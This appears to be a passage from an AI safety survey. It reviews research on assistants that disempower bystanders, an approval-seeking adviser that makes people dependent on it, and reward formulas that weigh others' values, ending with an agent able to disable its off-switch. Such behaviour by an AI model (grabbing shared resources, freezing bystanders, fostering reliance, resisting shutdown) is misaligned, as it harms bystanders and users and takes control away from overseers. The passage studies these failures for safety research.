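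An agent whose objective covers only one person can gain resources for that person by taking options from everyone else, because the objective doesn't count their loss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves the rest of the team nowhere to meet.

They define the harm to a bystander as

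disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant,

with both terms added up over a whole run and discounted. They also prove a condition under which harm must occur. Suppose the trained assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense four more times than the reference assistant does, after discounting, and each one costs the bystander at least half a bit. The bystander then loses overall unless everything else the assistant does adds 2 bits or more. The result is close to bookkeeping, but it makes clear that harm depends on how often an assistant takes such opportunities as well as on whether they exist.

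Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a series of goals while an assistant moved boxes for the user. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows how often the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
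|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked a narrow passage or stood on the bystander's goal. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. When assistants could freeze the bystander, those that inferred the user's goal did so whenever the bystander came near. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random.

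Using a random assistant as the reference may explain part of the 27% figure. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. Comparing the trained assistant with one that did nothing could give a higher rate.

In a further test, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had done harm, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user, however, earned significantly less reward. The agents in these grids competed for space, which counts as a resource here although nobody could store it. An assistant that maximised the user's options instead of its own still took space, but did so for the user.

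### Reliance as a resource

An agent that can only give advice has no tools to collect, but it can gain influence over the people who listen to it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can no longer find the way alone.

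Let ε be the share of occasions on which the person follows the advice instead of their own plan. After each message,

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman measures the person's power by the value they can still guarantee with their own plan, whatever the adviser says. Suppose a difficult task is worth 1 to the person, an easy one is worth nothing, and the adviser can always recommend the easy one. The person can then guarantee only 1 − ε per round.

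The adviser in the model seeks approval, and people who rely on it approve of it more. In Oberman's example, a message that encourages reliance loses 0.1 of approval immediately. If the person has no reliance on the adviser, the message raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. At γ = 0.95, these gains total 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in one of 16, so the best policy encourages reliance only in the longer session. If the session had no limit and reliance did not fade, the policy would encourage reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed the advice 47% of the time.

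Oberman compares this to acquiring resources, since the adviser uses influence to gain more of it. A check done only at launch cannot limit the loss, because the adviser's later messages change the reliance that the check measured. But the model leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead.

This example shows why the choice of measure matters, but not that rewarding an agent for human power fails, since this adviser never received such a reward. Under Heitzig and Potham's measure, growing reliance on a good adviser can raise a person's power because the adviser helps with their goals. Under Oberman's measure, that reliance can only lower the person's power, because the measure counts only what they could secure if the adviser turned against them. Oberman's measure therefore gives an agent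 less reason to become indispensable, but it also doesn't count help that people can't secure without the agent's goodwill.

### Protecting what other people can attain

A designer can also penalise an agent for leaving others worse off. The basic formula from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues changes the agent's reward when it finishes its task:

final reward = α₁ × own reward + γα₂ × average value of the final state to others.

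The coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. The formula averages over the value functions that others might have, so the agent needs a rough idea of what people want but not of who they are. AUP measures what the agent itself could still do, whereas this formula measures how well other people can expect to do.

In one of their experiments, two agents need the same resource. Each has to build a box in a workshop, and there is only one key. The first agent is learning, while the second follows a fixed routine. They act at the same time, so the first agent receives a share α₂ of the second agent's reward as they go. Every step carries a penalty of 1.

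| Weight on the other agent, α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The selfish agent has no further use for the key and keeps it only because returning it would lower its own reward by 1. Returning it would raise the other agent's reward by 90, so a weight just above 1/90 is enough to make the selfish agent return it. Raising the weight above 1 does not increase the combined reward and only changes which agent waits.

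Caring about others can also lead an agent to act against someone. In another example, a person's garden lies on the shortest path to an exit. The agent walks around the garden when it gives the owner a low weight, but when the weight is high, it also spends 50 to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer route too.

The capped formula gives no credit for making others better off than they were at the start. This removes the incentive for such projects when the harm to one person outweighs any loss the fence prevents. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll. The first agent moves the doll closer to most of the others under the basic formula, but leaves it where it was under the capped one, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

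An absolute penalty would make little sense here, because it would penalize returning the key as much as taking it. In AUP, however, counting gains stopped the agent from disabling its off-switch. Once the penalty covers only other people's losses, the agent can gather, without penalty, anything that nobody else would have used. It can also disable its off-switch, unless the designer's list of what people value includes being able to turn the agent off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic list and how to compare the losses of people whose rewards are on different scales.
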